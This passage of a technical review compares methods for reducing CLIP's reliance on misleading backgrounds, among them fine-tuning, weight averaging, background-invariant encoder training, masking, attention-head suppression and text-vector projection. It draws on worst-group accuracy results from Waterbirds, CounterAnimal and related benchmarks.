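Scores from different studies are hard to compare, even before any remedy is applied. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured 22.4% for a CLIP ViT-B/32, while Rubinstein and colleagues measured 83.6% for a CLIP ViT-L/14. Model size can't explain all of this gap, because two other studies measured between 44% and 48% for ViT-L/14 models trained on LAION data. Training data and the wording of the class names may explain much of the rest. The change in score within one study is therefore the useful measure of a remedy.

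### Fine-tuning and weight averaging

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on labelled images for a particular task. It can make CLIP less robust because it trains the model to rely on any spurious feature that helps predict the labels of those images. Fine-tuning also changes the encoder's weights, and training on the new task does nothing to preserve features that are useful only for other kinds of image.

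Fine-tuning usually adds a new classifier with random weights, and Kumar and colleagues described in 2022 how its large early errors can also distort the encoder's features. Their solution, LP-FT, trains the classifier first with the encoder frozen, and then trains both.

WiSE-FT, which Wortsman and colleagues introduced in the same year, averages the weights of the model before and after fine-tuning:

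$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{zero-shot}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

The averaged model is the original when α = 0 and the fine-tuned one when α = 1. Because these two models share a starting point, averaging their weights often keeps much of what each does well, whereas averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would normally produce a model that doesn't work. The averaged model is no slower than the original.

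Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, included both methods in a comparison on Waterbirds and on their own gender classification task, where the training images mostly show women in kitchens and men on construction sites. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for a CLIP ViT-B/16 when 95% or 100% of the training images have the usual background. The test sets are balanced.

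| Method | Waterbirds, 95% | Waterbirds, 100% | Gender, 95% | Gender, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 51.3 | 51.3 | 48.3 | 48.3 |
| New classifier, frozen encoder | 61.6 | 24.5 | 23.4 | 5.3 |
| LP-FT | 72.6 | 23.8 | 54.2 | 4.9 |
| WiSE-FT | 67.0 | 22.0 | 57.4 | 32.7 |

Fine-tuning with LP-FT raised accuracy on the worst group in both tasks when 5% of the training images were exceptions, because the model became better at telling the classes apart. When the training images included no exceptions, accuracy on the worst group fell far below that of zero-shot CLIP.

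Weight averaging recovered over half of that loss on the gender task but none of it on Waterbirds. A smaller α would have brought the Waterbirds model closer to the original 51.3%. But a developer normally chooses α by accuracy on validation images, and if these have the same correlation as the training images, the fine-tuned model will score higher on them. A developer can use WiSE-FT without knowing the spurious cue, but may need examples that break the correlation to choose α well.

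### Training the encoder to ignore backgrounds

Zaazou and Thomas's own method, BAP, retrains the image encoder before it meets the task:

1. They paste one object onto many random backgrounds and have the original encoder turn each composite into a vector.
2. They average these vectors. What the backgrounds contribute tends towards a constant that doesn't depend on the object, so the average mostly records the object. This is the object's anchor.
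3. They paste the object onto new backgrounds and train the encoder to give every composite a vector close to the anchor.

The method assumes that the vector of a scene is roughly the sum of an object vector and a background vector. To test this, Zaazou and Thomas compared the vector of each of 300,000 composites with the sum of the vectors for its object and background. For ViT-B/16 encoders, the average cosine similarity was 0.91 with SigLIP 2, 0.82 with CLIP and 0.72 with an ImageNet-trained network. These numbers may exaggerate how well the assumption holds. The image vectors of vision-language models all point in similar directions, so the sum of the vectors for two unrelated pictures might also score quite high, and the results need to be compared with that baseline.

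BAP with a new classifier on top reached a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 92.1% at 95% correlation between bird type and background, and 91.8% at 100%. A control model trained on the same composites, but with ordinary class labels, reached 82.7% and 71.4%. LP-FT reached 23.8% at 100% correlation, so most of the improvement over it could come from training on birds against random backgrounds. The anchors added another 20 points.

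The Waterbirds test gives BAP an advantage because its images closely resemble the training composites, which Zaazou and Thomas made from the same collections of birds and places. Their results on real photographs are more informative. On two birds from CounterAnimal, the brambling and the bulbul, BAP raised SigLIP 2's zero-shot worst-group accuracy from 36.3% to 56.7%. On cars and trucks from NICO++, it raised the same measure for a CLIP ConvNeXt from 56.5% to 63.1%, although the composites contained no trucks. Both tests required choosing between only two classes, which is much easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000.

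The anchors mattered more on real images than on synthetic ones. When Zaazou and Thomas replaced them with two arbitrary vectors, one per class, worst-group accuracy was still 90.2% on a synthetic task like the training data but fell as low as 11.7% on real images. The encoder had learned to ignore backgrounds but had also lost much of its ability to recognize objects.

BAP requires cut-out objects, though not many or very accurate ones. Results with fifty objects were within three points of those with the full set of about 5,000, if each object appeared on enough backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy was 91.6% with accurate outlines and 82.5% with plain rectangles. The developer must know that the misleading cue is in the background, but need not know which background it is. The main drawback is that the encoder becomes worse at recognising backgrounds, a loss that Zaazou and Thomas accept deliberately.

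### Removing the background from the picture

The cut-outs that raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-D can also serve as a remedy without retraining, but choosing the right mask is difficult. Rubinstein and colleagues compared two ways of choosing it on other test sets too. One is automatic and uses the certainty of five CLIP models, while the other uses the correct label. The table gives results for CLIP ViT-L/14 in per cent. UrbanCars is a set of car pictures with misleading surroundings.

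| Test | Whole picture | Automatic choice | Choice using the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 83.6 | 86.8 | 96.0 |
| UrbanCars, worst group | 87.2 | 95.2 | 100.0 |
| ImageNet-9, random backgrounds | 91.9 | 88.6 | 95.2 |

For tests with two classes, the last column may be too high even as an upper limit on what a better choice of mask could achieve. If a picture yields five cut-outs and CLIP guesses at random on each, at least one answer will be right 97% of the time, and the label-based method will select it. This calculation assumes that the answers are independent, which is not true of real cut-outs from the same picture, and Rubinstein and colleagues consider the method a close approximation to using the object's true outline. Even so, a score of 100% on UrbanCars doesn't prove that CLIP recognises every car once the background is removed.

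When the mask was chosen automatically, the gain on Waterbirds was only 3.2 points, and accuracy on ImageNet-9 fell by 3.3 points. A wrong mask is worse than no mask because it can remove the object and leave CLIP to classify a piece of background. AlphaCLIP marks the object but keeps the rest of the picture, so the object remains in the input even when the mask is wrong. With automatically chosen masks, it gained 1.0 point on ImageNet-9.

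Better detection scores don't guarantee better classification. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, Rubinstein and colleagues measured how often each method ranked a mask of the object above a mask of something else. The automatic method scored 89.6% and the label-based one 90.1%, yet their classification results on Waterbirds differed by 9.2 points.

Background removal has been tested more widely than most remedies, and it doesn't require anyone to name the misleading background. But it needs a segmentation model and several passes through the encoders for each picture, and it discards helpful surroundings. It doesn't directly help with texture or material, because removing the background from a picture of a knitted backpack leaves the knitted texture unchanged.

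### Suppressing background features inside CLIP

Instead of editing the picture, researchers can look for the parts of the encoder that carry background information and switch them off. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, do this by analysing CLIP's attention heads. A head collects information from the image patches and adds it to the summary vector. Let x_p be the vector of patch p, and a_p the attention that the head gives to it. A matrix W determines what the head passes on. Any such matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts, a procedure called singular value decomposition:

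$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^T$$

The head's contribution to the summary vector is then

$$\sum_i \sigma_i \Big(\sum_p a_p\, x_p \cdot u_i\Big)\, v_i$$

Each part i detects one pattern, u_i, in the patches and writes one direction, v_i, into the summary vector. The singular value σ_i sets its strength. If u_i responds to water and v_i points towards captions about the sea, this part will favour "waterbird" whatever the bird looks like. The method removes such parts as follows:

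1. It decomposes the matrix of every head in the last four layers of an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14. With 16 heads per layer and 64 parts per head, this gives 4,096 parts.
2. It converts each v_i into the space that CLIP's images and texts share.
3. It describes each v_i with a few phrases from a large dictionary of concepts. It adds the phrases one at a time, preferring those that explain what is still missing and that resemble the phrases already chosen. One part received "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter", and another "ocean beach" and "surf culture".
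4. A language model reads these lists and picks out the parts that concern backgrounds.
5. The program sets σ_i to zero for those parts and leaves the others unchanged.

Removing selected parts of the model's attention heads raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 47.9% to 70.6%, and overall accuracy from 73.5% to 82.7%. Neither selecting nor removing the parts required images or further training. Removing the same number of randomly chosen parts lowered both accuracies slightly, so the gain depended on which parts were removed. An earlier method, TextSpan, switches off whole heads after a person has read descriptions of them. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.0% in the same test, so working with parts of heads added only 2.6 points.

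*Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses CLIP's errors to find the heads. It takes validation pictures in which the bird and background don't match, and compares the heads that contribute most when CLIP is wrong with those that contribute most when it is right. Heads that stand out mainly in the errors presumably carry the misleading cue, so the method replaces their output with its average over the dataset. It also strengthens the heads that stand out in the correct answers, using GPT-4o's list of visual differences between the classes. Replacing the output of the first set helped less than strengthening the second, and doing both worked best.

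Joseph and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each of CLIP's 768-number internal vectors as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 49,152. They selected features that were more active, on average, when a picture had a particular background, and set them to zero.

| Method | Encoder | Worst group before | Worst group after | Information about the cue |
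|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular vectors, Gentile and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 47.9% | 70.6% | That it is a background |
| Attention heads, Yeo and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 49.7% | 73.3% | Background labels for validation pictures |
| Attention heads, Yeo and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 44.5% | 74.6% | Background labels for validation pictures |
| Sparse autoencoder, Joseph and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 22.4% | 24.6% | Background labels for training pictures |

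When Yeo and colleagues used CLIP's own predictions as the background labels, worst-group accuracy was 61.8% for ViT-B/16 and 75.5% for ViT-L/14. Hand-made labels are therefore not always necessary, but someone still has to specify land and water as the backgrounds to look for.

The gain from the sparse autoencoder is very small. The percentages are consistent with a worst group of 642 pictures, of which CLIP got 144 right before the change and 158 after it. Joseph and colleagues report the best autoencoder for each of 12 layers, and the table shows the best of those layers, so some of the 14 extra correct answers may be due to chance. When they allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4%, accuracy in the worst group reached 36.6%.

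### From Waterbirds to CounterAnimal

A method can succeed on Waterbirds by removing information about land and water, the only two backgrounds in the test. CounterAnimal has many more backgrounds and classes. Yeo and colleagues applied several methods to its hard photographs. For their own method, they reused the heads they had found with Waterbirds. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
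|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged CLIP | 54.8 | 66.1 | 72.7 |
| TextSpan | 52.6 | 62.5 | 71.4 |
| Yeo and colleagues | 55.2 | 66.3 | 73.8 |

TextSpan had raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by between 8 and 17 points for these encoders, but here it made all three worse. Yeo and colleagues' method raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 points. With ViT-L/14, that is about 12 more photographs classified correctly out of 5,926.

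CounterAnimal may understate the value of these methods, because much of its gap remained even after Rubinstein and colleagues removed the backgrounds, and suppressing background features could not close that part. But if background accounts for about two-fifths of the gap, as the cut-outs suggested, a method that completely removed its effect should gain several points. Heads that carry information about land and water may have little to do with snow, sky or grass. They may also carry information that helps to distinguish similar animals, which would matter more for ImageNet's classes than for two kinds of bird.

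Gentile and colleagues' main results don't include a comparable test. Their method could in principle suppress texture features too, since some of the parts they found represent textures and colours. That would be risky, because stripes that are irrelevant to recognising a backpack help to identify a zebra.

### Adjusting the class descriptions

CLIP's answer depends on text vectors as well as on the image vector, so another option is to change the text side. If b is a vector of length 1 that represents the difference between a land and a water background, subtracting the part of a class vector t that lies along b gives

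$$t' = t - (t \cdot b)\,b$$

The new vector t' is at right angles to b, so changing the image vector along b no longer affects its dot product with t'. Ortho-Cali (Chuang and colleagues, 2023) combines this kind of projection with a correction that brings related descriptions closer together. In Yeo and colleagues' tests, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 49.7% to 68.1% for ViT-B/16 and from 44.5% to 73.3% for ViT-L/14, but lowered it from 50.3% to 18.1% for ViT-H/14. On CounterAnimal's hard photographs, it lowered the accuracy of all three encoders, by up to 6.1 points. The user also has to describe the misleading backgrounds in advance.

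Test-time prompt tuning replaces the words around the class name in CLIP's text prompt with adjustable vectors, and optimises them separately for each picture before CLIP classifies it. *Spurious Feature Eraser*, by Ma and colleagues (2024), uses this technique to reduce CLIP's reliance on misleading features. There are no labels at test time, so the rule for adjusting the vectors has to define which features are misleading, and a poor rule could suppress features of the object instead.

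Prompt tuning also can't restore evidence of an object once the image vector has lost it. It needs additional computation for every picture, because each adjustment changes the text vectors of all the listed classes.

### Multimodal language models

Neither background removal nor any of the encoder repairs comes with a test in LLaVA or a similar system.

A repair to the encoder would affect LLaVA only if it changed the patch vectors, because LLaVA takes those as input rather than the summary vector. Yeo and colleagues correct only the contributions that make up the summary vector, so their method would leave LLaVA's input unchanged. Gentile and colleagues edit weights that also process the patches, so LLaVA would receive different vectors, possibly with weaker background information. BAP would also change the patch vectors, but only as a side effect of training the final image vector. With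 either of the last two methods, the network that connects the encoder to the language model might need retraining, because it was trained on the original vectors.

Removing background information is also less attractive in these systems, because a user may ask LLaVA where the bench is or what is odd about the picture, whereas a classifier only has to name the bench. Yeo and colleagues found that, on Waterbirds, some of CLIP's heads encode the background itself and others link the background with a kind of bird. Switching off the linking heads reduced CLIP's ability to name the background much less than switching off the background heads. If the same separation exists for other objects and scenes, a repair could weaken the link between pools and swimming trunks without removing information about the pool.
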